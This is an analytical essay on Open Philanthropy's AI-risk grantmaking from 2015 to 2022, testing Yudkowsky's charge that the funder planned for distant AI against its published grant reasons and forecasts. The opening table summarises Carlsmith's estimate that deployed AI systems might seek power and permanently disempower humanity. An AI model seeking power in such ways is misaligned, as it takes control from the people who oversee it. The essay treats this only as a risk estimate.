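Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation are feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
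| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

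Yudkowsky calls this a Multiple Stage Fallacy, his name for splitting an event into many steps, giving each too low a probability, and multiplying the probabilities into a reassuringly small number. The product is sensitive to the credences, and adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from 5% to 12%. But lowering the credences would shrink it just as easily, so this sensitivity alone doesn't show that Carlsmith's answer was too low.

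The 5% figure partly reflects Carlsmith's 35% credence that such AI won't be feasible by 2070. If it is feasible, his estimate of the risk is about 8%. That number is fairer to compare with Yudkowsky's complaint, which is about the chance of ruin if someone builds superintelligence. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to over 10%.

Both authors had moved past Yudkowsky's thresholds before ChatGPT. This isn't the evidence he asked for, because writing a report didn't give either of them control of the budget. But Yudkowsky presents the two reports as representative of the organisation, and if they were, its views had probably started to change before ChatGPT made that respectable.

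### What leaders, staff and advisers believed

Karnofsky's own estimates matter more than either report because he oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. A long reply, evidently his, gives the views he held in November 2021 and had broadly held for several years. He put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was about ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her usually expected AI to take longer.

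Yudkowsky's case is weaker on risk. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, a remark quoted in the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2025 he indicated that he had held this view for most of the period. Yudkowsky answered that "takeover" might include many good outcomes as well as bad ones. Another commenter took Karnofsky to mean something catastrophic, which seems the more natural reading.

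Other people's recollections differ. One detailed reply is apparently by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Its author recalls working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Shah did his doctorate, while Open Philanthropy funded it. He agreed that, if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation in about 2020, a 30-year median and a 10% risk were roughly right, and said he had some knowledge of this beyond public information. A second reply, which Shah calls "Buck's take", is apparently by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He recalled that many staff had shorter medians and higher risk estimates, and that most people working on the AI grants thought takeover more likely than Carlsmith did.

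Will MacAskill remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report, and that in 2017 some close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord had better evidence about a different group. In 2017 he asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. He looked them up and found medians of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These medians largely refute the part of Yudkowsky's claim about "Oxford EA" that concerns timelines, but those researchers were not deciding Open Philanthropy's grants.

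Open Philanthropy also had more than one timeline model. According to Shah, an earlier report by Tom Davidson gave significantly longer timelines than Cotra's, and Davidson's later report on how fast AI would take off gave significantly shorter ones. Open Philanthropy published the later report two months after ChatGPT's release, but someone who did much of the engineering for it said Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the next year on feedback and checks. The publication date could still suggest that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short timelines were acceptable, but Shah argued that a timid bureaucracy could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and polished a long report in two months.

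### Whether those beliefs decided the grants

Shlegeris's main objection, which doesn't depend on how many staff had short timelines, was that Open Philanthropy's decisions were strongly affected by whether they were good in worlds where AI comes within 30 years or the risk is above 10%. Many staff thought it was easier to make a difference in those worlds, so they put extra effort there. His sense was that most of the AI safety money was aimed at them. He thought Open Philanthropy's AI safety work would have been massively different if it had followed the rule "do whatever's best assuming AI is in >30 years and risk is <10%".

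In the terms used earlier, he denies that the funder conditioned on the worldview Yudkowsky attributes to it. In support, he cites Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He wrote that this belief was important to how highly he planned to prioritise the cause, and that without it AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

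The essay is the best single piece of evidence in the exchange because it predates ChatGPT by six years, was written by the person in charge, and connects a belief to a decision about money. A funder that planned only for its median date would have had no reason to care about a 10% chance of early arrival. However, the essay doesn't support everything Shlegeris said. It is about the priority of AI as a cause, and doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy then chose projects suited to early arrival. Shlegeris also believed the similar claim about risk, but acknowledged that he had offered no evidence for it.

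Karnofsky says that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing those things. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full probability distribution over its future price. He already thought urgent action was worthwhile given a chance of AGI by 2036 somewhere between 10% and 50%, so a better estimate within that range had limited value to him. He is recalling his own disputed decisions, and no one in the thread produced planning documents from the period, but his account is consistent with what he wrote in 2016.

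The beliefs that mattered were the staff's, because the donors rarely intervened. A commenter replying to lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes* says that Good Ventures historically almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it.

### Credence and influence

A funder can think a hypothesis is unlikely and still base most of its budget on it. One way to measure the hypothesis's influence is to estimate how much money the funder would move if it became certain the hypothesis was false.

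Take a funder dividing its AI money between a project that helps only if AI comes early and one that helps only if AI comes late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early project does 12 times as much good in its world as the late project does in its own, with the square-root returns of the worked example. If $p$ is the credence in early arrival, the early project's share of the money is

$$\frac{(12p)^2}{(12p)^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

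At $p = 0.1$, the early project gets 64% of the money. All of that money would move if the funder learned that AI would come late, so a hypothesis with a credence of 10% has an influence of 64%. The early project gets most of the money at any credence in early AI above 1 in 13. Shlegeris could therefore be right that most of the funding targeted shorter timelines even if everything Yudkowsky says about the organisation's median is true.

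Even if Shlegeris's reply is right, someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs would still have divided the money differently, because the early project's share is 99% at $p = 0.5$. They would probably also have moved money into AI from other causes, since the whole field looks more valuable when early arrival is more likely.

Yudkowsky had asked whether dissenting "views" were allowed to have power over funding. Karnofsky's 2016 essay indicates fairly clearly that they were, if a view is a possible state of the world that the funder plans for. If a view is instead a person's overall probability distribution, the question is whether people with short median timelines and high risk estimates decided grants. Shlegeris says many staff fitted that description, but he named no grant that one of them had got approved against the leadership's judgement. When Shlegeris asked whether his claims, if true, would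 change Yudkowsky's overall stance, Yudkowsky moved on to other objections. Shlegeris concluded that his claims weren't central to the charge after all.

Evidence from the time suggests that the median timeline itself had some influence. In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo suggested that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 might hardly affect what they worked on. Cotra (2021) disagreed in *AMA*, saying that the difference would change Open Philanthropy's prioritisation and that the organisation was running internal projects that could convince it of timelines much shorter than her report's. Shah, however, wrote in 2025 that the organisation's beliefs about timelines and risk made little difference to its grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to focus on scenarios that are easier to influence.

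Cotra and Shah can both be right. Shah was talking about the choice between technical projects, which a modest credence in early arrival may be enough to decide. Cotra was talking about the organisation's priorities in general, including how much AI should get relative to everything else, where that credence multiplies the value of the whole field. So if a 30-year median did damage, it probably affected the size of the AI budget more than the mix of technical research within it.

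### Money offered "just in case"

Yudkowsky answered that a funder who thinks ruin is unlikely pays for the wrong work even when planning for ruin. He expects that if a funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, but that the funder will pay for some papers just in case, those papers will do more harm than good. Shlegeris said this poorly described the attitudes of the staff involved.

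Yudkowsky also objected to the message that such funding sends. He imagined a steamship that has hit an iceberg. As he shouts for people to get to the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces that, by his analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The man partly agrees with Yudkowsky, but passengers who were about to move may now sit down again. Quietly paying for lifeboat research wouldn't undo the effect of the man's speech.

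Shlegeris replied that the analogy leaves out the man's other activities, since Open Philanthropy was among the main organisations acting on the possibility of AI within 20 years. Yudkowsky said it depends on what would have happened without the man. He supposed that Open Philanthropy's staff believe even fewer people would have listened to MIRI without it. He suspected that only ChatGPT changed public opinion, and that Open Philanthropy's influence was strongly negative afterwards. Neither side offered evidence about what would have happened without Open Philanthropy, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question.

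One version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds when a funder's credence in early AI is distinguished from that belief's influence on its grants. Early warnings, like the urgent policy work in the worked example, can do harm if AI comes late. Suppose a loud public warning does 10 units of good if AI comes early and 2 units of harm if it comes late. A funder with a 10% credence in early arrival expects a net loss of 0.8 units and declines, while a funder with a 50% credence expects a gain of 4 and funds it. The warning breaks even at a credence of about 17%. Technical research does little harm if AI comes late, so low credence and high leverage can lead to the same grants as high credence. That may not be true of public warnings, so a funder with Yudkowsky's beliefs would most likely have acted differently there.

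An anonymous commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short AI timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, some people near the funder took short timelines more seriously than they would say in public. But their reason was a worry about speeding up AI development, which is a more respectable motive than the fear of contemptuous looks in Yudkowsky's theory.

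Shah recalled few public communication projects that were ready for funding in 2020, and said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund them. Karnofsky argued that doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have made things worse. He remembered that many of them wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and less effort on policy. Some also wanted the funder to maximise the amount it gave away. Even assuming AGI is now a year away, he doesn't wish he had followed that advice. His examples are a good reason not to assume that better forecasts would have produced better grants, but they don't rebut the complaint about public alarm, which was more about changing what was said than about spending faster.

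Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports themselves. He had not simply agreed with them, but he saw them as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, and thought it was progress that people could now argue in that much detail. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but complained that they didn't recognise how hard it is to form beliefs that funders and friends haven't influenced. He said elsewhere that he probably wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on.

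### Whether grantees adapted

A funder's beliefs can also affect research without deciding any particular grant. Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy's views shaped its grantees' work because the funder selected people who fitted its outlook and because researchers knew implicitly what would keep the money coming. He declined to estimate how much each contributed. If he is right, counting grants aimed at short timelines would overstate how seriously anyone was pursuing that possibility, because the researchers would have softened their conclusions to suit the funder.

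When Shah was at CHAI, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question. They refused to tell him because they didn't want grantees to fit their work too closely to the funder's views. Shah found this frustrating and argued that CHAI's researchers were opinionated enough to handle knowing the funder's views. Yudkowsky, by contrast, recalls staff telling him which premises to address. Different staff may well have behaved differently, and MIRI, as an applicant with unpopular views, was in a different position from CHAI.

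A funder that keeps quiet about its beliefs avoids only part of the problem. Applicants could guess Open Philanthropy's beliefs from Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, and a funder can select like-minded people without telling them what it believes. Shah accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He also thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but mainly because of its reputation for good thinking, much as many people on LessWrong defer to Yudkowsky. If so, Open Philanthropy would still have had this influence even if it had hidden its beliefs perfectly from its grantees.

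Yudkowsky's one concrete example is weak. He said a funder could hire superforecasters and get a 1% probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who took this to refer to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament noted that the superforecasters there had given at least 5%.

The forecasters' errors also count against his theory, because forecasters who wanted to match Open Philanthropy's views would have predicted much faster progress than they did. In 2022 they expected the most expensive AI training run to cost 35 million dollars in 2024 and 100 million in 2030, while Cotra's 2020 report had projected a billion-dollar run by 2025. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt says in the thread that Open Philanthropy paid for a separate set of forecasts he organised, and that those also underestimated progress. But so did skilled, AI-focused forecasters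 he consulted as a check, which suggests an error common among forecasters more than deference to a client.

Yudkowsky then suggested that Open Philanthropy rewards disagreement only if it points towards longer timelines and lower risk, so that the organisation can look open-minded without giving anything up. He cited the AI Worldviews Contest, where by his account all the money went to such critiques. Most of the winning essays did lean that way, though Schukraft had pointed out that such contests tend to select for sceptics. A commenter replied that the opposite story was just as easy to tell, in which a funder wants forecasters more alarmed than itself so that its own views look moderate. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should give somewhat more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters had been honest and were simply bad at forecasting AI.

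A theory of adaptation that can explain both agreement and disagreement with the funder is very hard to test against what grantees write. A fairer test would compare researchers' private estimates before and after Open Philanthropy funded them, or compare grantees with similar researchers it turned down. Nobody in the exchange had either kind of data, so the case for adaptation rests on general knowledge of how organisations behave, and the case against it rests mainly on Shah's memory of one conversation.

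## Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2015 to 2022, tested against the single-worldview rule

Shlegeris's reply to Yudkowsky implies that if Open Philanthropy had planned as if it were certain that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was under 10%, it would have passed over some of what it funded before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy published pages on its grants, usually with the amount, the date and at least a sentence of reasons. We can therefore check whether a funder sure of both assumptions would still have ranked each large grant highly.

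The pages may leave out awkward reasons for a grant, because someone other than the grant's investigator usually wrote them and the grantee often reviewed them before publication. But the two most informative pages are about grants from 2016 and 2017, when nobody could have written them with the 2025 argument in mind.

### What the rule would favour

A funder certain that AI was more than 30 years away would fund things that keep their value for decades, such as academic centres, doctoral students, basic theory, and institutions that could still be advising governments in the 2040s. It might also save the money, an option this test leaves out. It would see little point in buying influence over whichever company is ahead today, or in refining safety techniques for today's systems.

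The verdicts below depend mostly on dates, because the risk half of the rule matters less. In the worked example, multiplying the risk by the same factor in every world left the ranking of AI projects unchanged, and on many moral views even a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify a large AI budget. The ranking does change if the funder thinks the risk is low because the technical problem is easy, since research on the hardest versions of the problem then loses value. Among these grants, that applies mainly to those for MIRI.

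### The MIRI grant of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the coming year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It explained its reasons at unusual length because it and others had found MIRI so hard to assess.

The review covered MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, a highly theoretical programme on how to design reliable reasoning systems. MIRI picked five recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. MIRI wanted one of the results kept confidential, so only Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed it. Open Philanthropy had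 four technical advisers, the AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the other four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group then met for a full day.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of their discussion, its advisers thought the five results together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that was true, the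 poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the conversations it was already having.

The advisers' views on relevance bear more directly on the test. They generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They had a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A funder that had ruled out early AI would have had no reason to consider that objection, but Open Philanthropy gave it as one of its reasons for doubting the agenda. The only AI timeline mentioned in its account is a short one, and it counted against MIRI. How much it counted is unclear, because the advisers also had doubts that didn't depend on when transformative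 AI arrived.

Yudkowsky has a better case on risk. Open Philanthropy described MIRI as assigning "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents", which suggests its own estimate was lower. However, it gave this pessimism as a reason to fund MIRI, because it wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could fail.

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected this because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI, but not to endorse it so strongly as to meet all its needs. The amount it chose was also close to what it expected to offer its stronger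 academic grantees.

Some of the reasons for giving more than zero look like expected-value weighting. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially as conventional funders were unlikely to do so. Other reasons were based on what MIRI had already done. It had been early to describe the alignment problem, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. A funder could accept these reasons whatever it believed about AI timelines. But none of the three decision procedures produces the $500,000 figure unless the funder also estimates how much good the signal itself will do.

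A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gave a harsher account of this grant, saying that Open Philanthropy could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure for signalling reasons. The commenter thought this fitted a rumour that Open Philanthropy wanted people to think it didn't take MIRI seriously, because academics it had interviewed dismissed MIRI as cranks.

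The commenter is right about the signalling, but the range started at zero, so $500,000 was a third of the way up. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had a reputation problem, and wrote that some mainstream researchers were reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. But it didn't mention its own reputation as a reason for the size of the grant, and it could have given nothing if it had simply wanted to look dismissive.

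Yudkowsky recalls that staff presented Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as the premises for MIRI's funding. The reports came out in 2020 and 2021, so they can't explain the 2016 decision. The staff he spoke to may have meant later decisions, or similar views may have influenced grants before anyone wrote them up.

The later grants fit his account somewhat better. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had rejected about a year earlier. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years on a committee's recommendation, and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 MIRI announced a larger grant from Open Philanthropy, of $7.7 million over two years. By then Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI substantial sums, though its advisers had expected MIRI's main agenda to be of little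 use if AI came soon. A funder planning for distant AI might do the same. This is still weak evidence, because MIRI had announced a second agenda based on machine learning in May 2016 and the money supported the whole organisation.

### OpenAI and the Berkeley centre

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would fund.

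Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why its grant to OpenAI was so much larger than its other grants in the field. It explained this partly by saying that AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

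Both sides of the 2025 dispute can cite this explanation. "Sooner than expected" implies that Open Philanthropy thought AI would probably take more than 20 years, which is roughly what Yudkowsky says it believed. But Open Philanthropy also used the possibility that it was wrong to justify one of its largest AI grants, as Shlegeris says.

Some of the reasons for the grant would still apply if AI were certainly far away. Open Philanthropy hoped to understand AI research better, get to know top researchers, and make safety work more respectable. It also thought plans for ten or more years ahead were unreliable, and preferred to be able to react to many different situations. A funder certain that AI was far away might have paid something for these benefits, but it would have been much less likely to pay $10 million a year, because the leading AI company of 2017 might well be irrelevant by 2047.

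The size of the OpenAI grant is more telling when compared with Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the centre would help researchers enter the field, let existing ones spend more time on safety, and establish the subject within mainstream AI research. These are good reasons to fund the centre whether advanced AI comes in 15 years or 50, and the grant page gives no date for its arrival.

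CHAI is the sort of project that a funder planning for distant AI should want to expand. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.1 million a year and knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon. Within a year, Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI nine times as much annually. It did have other reasons to start small with CHAI, because the centre couldn't have used $7 million at once and Russell had applied for a large government grant. Still, the relative sums are much more consistent with a funder that put a lot of weight on early AI than with one that had ruled it out.

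The OpenAI grant has possible explanations that have nothing to do with timelines. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships, but they could still have influenced the decision. A commenter in the 2025 exchange suggested instead that the grant might only show how good OpenAI's Sam Altman was at raising money. That fits less well with Open Philanthropy's account, in which OpenAI asked about funding for safety research and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership.

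### Policy, doctoral students and alignment research

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the largest grant in the sample, $55 million over five years to launch the think tank CSET under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to have good advice on AI "over the long run". It worried that national security officials were too focused on technological superiority, which could make accidents and arms races more likely. The grant was large partly because starting a new centre requires a long commitment.

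Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant don't include an AI timeline, but two of the risks it stated depend on one. It thought that the grant might come too early to produce useful advice, and that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators' attention to AI too soon. Someone certain that AI was over 30 years away would have had more reason to worry about both, but might still have thought it worthwhile to build a respected institution and train people for government well in advance. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives CSET as an example of advice on issues likely to matter for transformative AI, such as competition between great powers. That explains why a funder worried about AI would support CSET, but not how soon the funder expected AI to arrive. "Either way" is the fairest verdict, though it is the least secure in the sample and involves the most money.

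The doctoral fellowships are easier to classify. The first class, in 2018, had seven machine learning students and cost about $1.2 million over five years. Open Philanthropy gave them a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable, and hoped they would form a community interested in the long-term effects of AI. A student who started in 2018 could be doing independent research by the mid-2020s and still be working in the 2050s, so the fellowships are useful on most AI timelines.

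Open Philanthropy had begun supporting AI safety in 2015 with a similarly flexible project. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes a call for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", part of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. Tuna and Moskovitz contributed $1 million, according to Forbes India. The call covered projects by individuals and small teams as well as new centres for policy and forecasting, and didn't depend on advanced AI arriving by a particular date.

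The grants closest to ChatGPT's release are harder to judge because Open Philanthropy explained them less. In 2021 it recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, which it described only as a new institution working on AI alignment to reduce global catastrophic risks. In 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months. A funder with almost any view of AI timelines might support a new alignment organisation, so the default verdict is "either way", although this partly reflects the lack of detail.

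Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records another $14.5 million. The advisers who reviewed MIRI had associated deep learning with the early scenario. If transformative AI comes after 2052, it may well use other methods, so a funder sure of such a late date would probably prefer research that didn't depend on today's systems. Some of the work could carry over to whatever replaces deep learning, so this conclusion is weaker than the one for OpenAI.

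### Verdicts and dollars

Open Philanthropy didn't classify its grants this way, so the verdicts in the table are this report's own judgements, based on the stated reasons. The totals include the main renewals before ChatGPT's release but may leave out smaller grants.

| Recipient | Grants | Total, $ million | Verdict | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | 1.0 | Either way | Open call for research |
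| MIRI | 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 | 14.6 | Either way | Recognition and diversity of research; its main agenda suits distant AI |
| CHAI | 2016, 2021 | 17.5 | Either way | Builds an academic field |
| OpenAI | 2017 | 30.0 | Only if AI may come soon | Influence over a current leader |
| Doctoral fellowships | 2018 to 2022 classes | 8.7 | Either way | Long research careers |
| CSET | 2019, two in 2021 | 101.9 | Either way, insecure | Lasting institution, but possibly premature |
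| Redwood Research | 2021, 2022 | 20.1 | Either way, insecure | General alignment research; few reasons given |
| Deep learning alignment projects | 2022 | 14.5 | Only if AI may come soon, insecure | Research on current methods |

The CHAI figure includes a renewal of about $12 million over five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the renewal amount as revised in 2024. The fellowship total is the amount for the first class plus the amounts Open Philanthropy lists for the next four classes.

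Of the $208.3 million in the table, about 21% went to grants that make sense only if AI may come soon, and about 79% to grants that make sense either way. None went to grants that make sense only if AI is far off. The grants to MIRI come closest, and counting all of them in that class would raise its share to about 7%.

These shares depend heavily on a few judgements. Counting CSET among the grants for early AI raises that class from 21% to 70% of the money, and adding Redwood raises it to 80%. If CSET is instead left out, on the grounds that Shlegeris was talking about AI safety and not policy in general, the early class is 42% of the remainder, or 61% with Redwood. His impression that most of the safety money targeted shorter timelines could therefore be correct, but the published reasons don't establish it.

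The sample is also incomplete. The table includes only about $27 million of technical grants for 2022, while 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, counted $62.1 million, excluding evaluations of AI systems. That count is rough because 22tom classified most grants by name. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives a running total of over $450 million across more than 320 grants, but this includes years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't be used to calculate what share of 2015–2022 funding the sample covers.

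The table counts against a strict version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy always made grants as if AI were distant. If it had, it would have had no reason to pay extra for influence over OpenAI in case AI came within 20 years. This one clear exception refutes "always" if the stated reason was a real one, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy usually did.

Grants that a funder would favour whether it acted on one worldview or weighed several can't show which it did, however large they are. In the worked example with diminishing returns, training researchers got 35 of 100 units both under expected-value weighting and when the funder planned only for the late world. Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI and its fellows is ambiguous in the same way. We would learn more from the amounts than from the fact that it funded them at all, so the difference in size between the OpenAI and CHAI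 grants is more useful than either grant alone.

### Staff time and missing applicants

A funder's grants also depend on what its staff have time to investigate. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI for a $500,000 grant took four advisers, eight outside academics, a hundred hours of Dewey's time and a day-long meeting. A small team could not have reviewed every grant that closely and distributed tens of millions of dollars a year. To distribute that much, it would have had to make a few large grants to people it trusted and let them decide how to spend the money.

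Open Philanthropy relied on a few people in making its AI grants. It based much of its case for CHAI on Russell, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. It also relied repeatedly on the same few staff. Nick Beckstead, who later announced the Future Fund's prize, led the MIRI investigation while he was the program officer for scientific research, and was also the investigator for Redwood's first grants. Large, long grants to a few institutions could easily come from a funder in a hurry with too few staff, as well as from one with decades to spare.

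Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, later confirmed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding and that the organization had struggled to hire them. His forum comment, evidently written some time after ChatGPT's release, described the previous year or two. When Open Philanthropy looked into what it was missing, he said, it was surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready for funding. The field was smaller in 2016, so good projects were probably at least as scarce then.

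The early grants also suggest that there were few projects to fund. Open Philanthropy had to help create CHAI and CSET before it could support their work, and it cited MIRI's readiness to use more money as a point in its favour. If hardly anyone was proposing emergency projects in case AI arrived early, or projects suited only to AI arriving much later, their absence from the table is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy would have rejected them.

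Open Philanthropy chose 10 students from more than 380 applicants in 2020 and only 4 from 397 for the 2021 class, so a lack of applicants doesn't explain the small number of fellowships. Either few applicants combined technical ability with a serious interest in the long-term effects of AI, or Open Philanthropy set a very high bar. The low acceptance rate is compatible with almost any view of when AI will arrive. A funder who thought AI might arrive within 15 years, and that the field badly needed researchers, might have set the bar lower, but might also have kept it high because weak fellows would have taken up supervisors' time and damaged the programme's reputation.

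Rejected proposals would be much better evidence, but Open Philanthropy doesn't publish them. The MIRI grant is a partial exception, because the public can see the larger sum that Open Philanthropy considered and its reasons for refusing it. The most useful records would cover cases where a project for early AI and an equally good project for distant AI competed for the same money. If Open Philanthropy regularly chose the project for distant AI, Yudkowsky's account would look much stronger, even if Open Philanthropy's published reasons never mentioned a date.

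## Open Philanthropy's separate budgets for different worldviews

Besides choosing between AI projects such as CHAI, OpenAI and MIRI, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money AI should get compared with farm animals, global health and other causes whose value depends on quite different beliefs. It chose worldview diversification, for which Karnofsky gave several arguments in 2016. In early 2018 it turned the idea into a tentative plan for separate budgets.

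### Uncertainty and diminishing returns

Karnofsky first gave the case against diversifying. Investors diversify partly because going bankrupt is much worse than earning a low return. A foundation that accomplishes nothing suffers no comparable penalty, so Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, caring only about the expected amount of good it did. A risk-neutral funder that has identified the best bet would seem to have no reason to fund anything else.

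His first answer was that it was deeply uncertain which worldview was the best bet, and that spending more on a cause brings diminishing returns. He thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and he guessed that beyond that level, ten times the money does only twice the good.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others. Equal shares then produce 5 + 9 = 14 units. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that putting the whole budget into the best worldview does only twice as much good there as a tenth would. That produces 10 units. Concentrating the budget would do more good than splitting it equally only if the same sum did more than nine times as much good in the best worldview as in any other.

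This is expected-value weighting, and it doesn't actually recommend equal shares. If Karnofsky's guess held at every scale, the good done by $x$ dollars would grow as $x^{\log_{10} 2}$, and the best share for a worldview with score $c$ would be proportional to

$$c^{1/(1-\log_{10} 2)}.$$

For a score of 5, this comes to exactly 10. The best worldview would get 10 of 19 parts, or about 53% of the money, and each of the others would get about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units.

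Karnofsky also considered mistakes the funder can't detect. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but the funder can't tell which. Splitting the budget equally produces at least 1,008 units, while putting everything into the apparent favourite produces 208 in expectation. Nearly all of this difference comes from diminishing returns. With constant returns, putting everything into one worldview would give the funder a one in ten chance of 10,000 units, which has the same expected value as a certain 1,000.

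The argument fails if one worldview has a far higher expected value than the rest, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Some people would focus on the far future even if they were over 99% sure that the arguments for doing so were misguided, because the payoff would be so large if the arguments were right. Karnofsky tended to think the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value", partly because he didn't fully trust the method of calculation that ranked one far above the others.

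### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky next makes an argument that doesn't depend on a common scale. He imagines ten people whose values differ in ways that no amount of learning would change. Before they know who will be rich, they negotiate over how to use whatever money they end up with. They might agree that anyone who gets vastly more than the others will put some of it into each person's most important cause, up to the point of diminishing returns.

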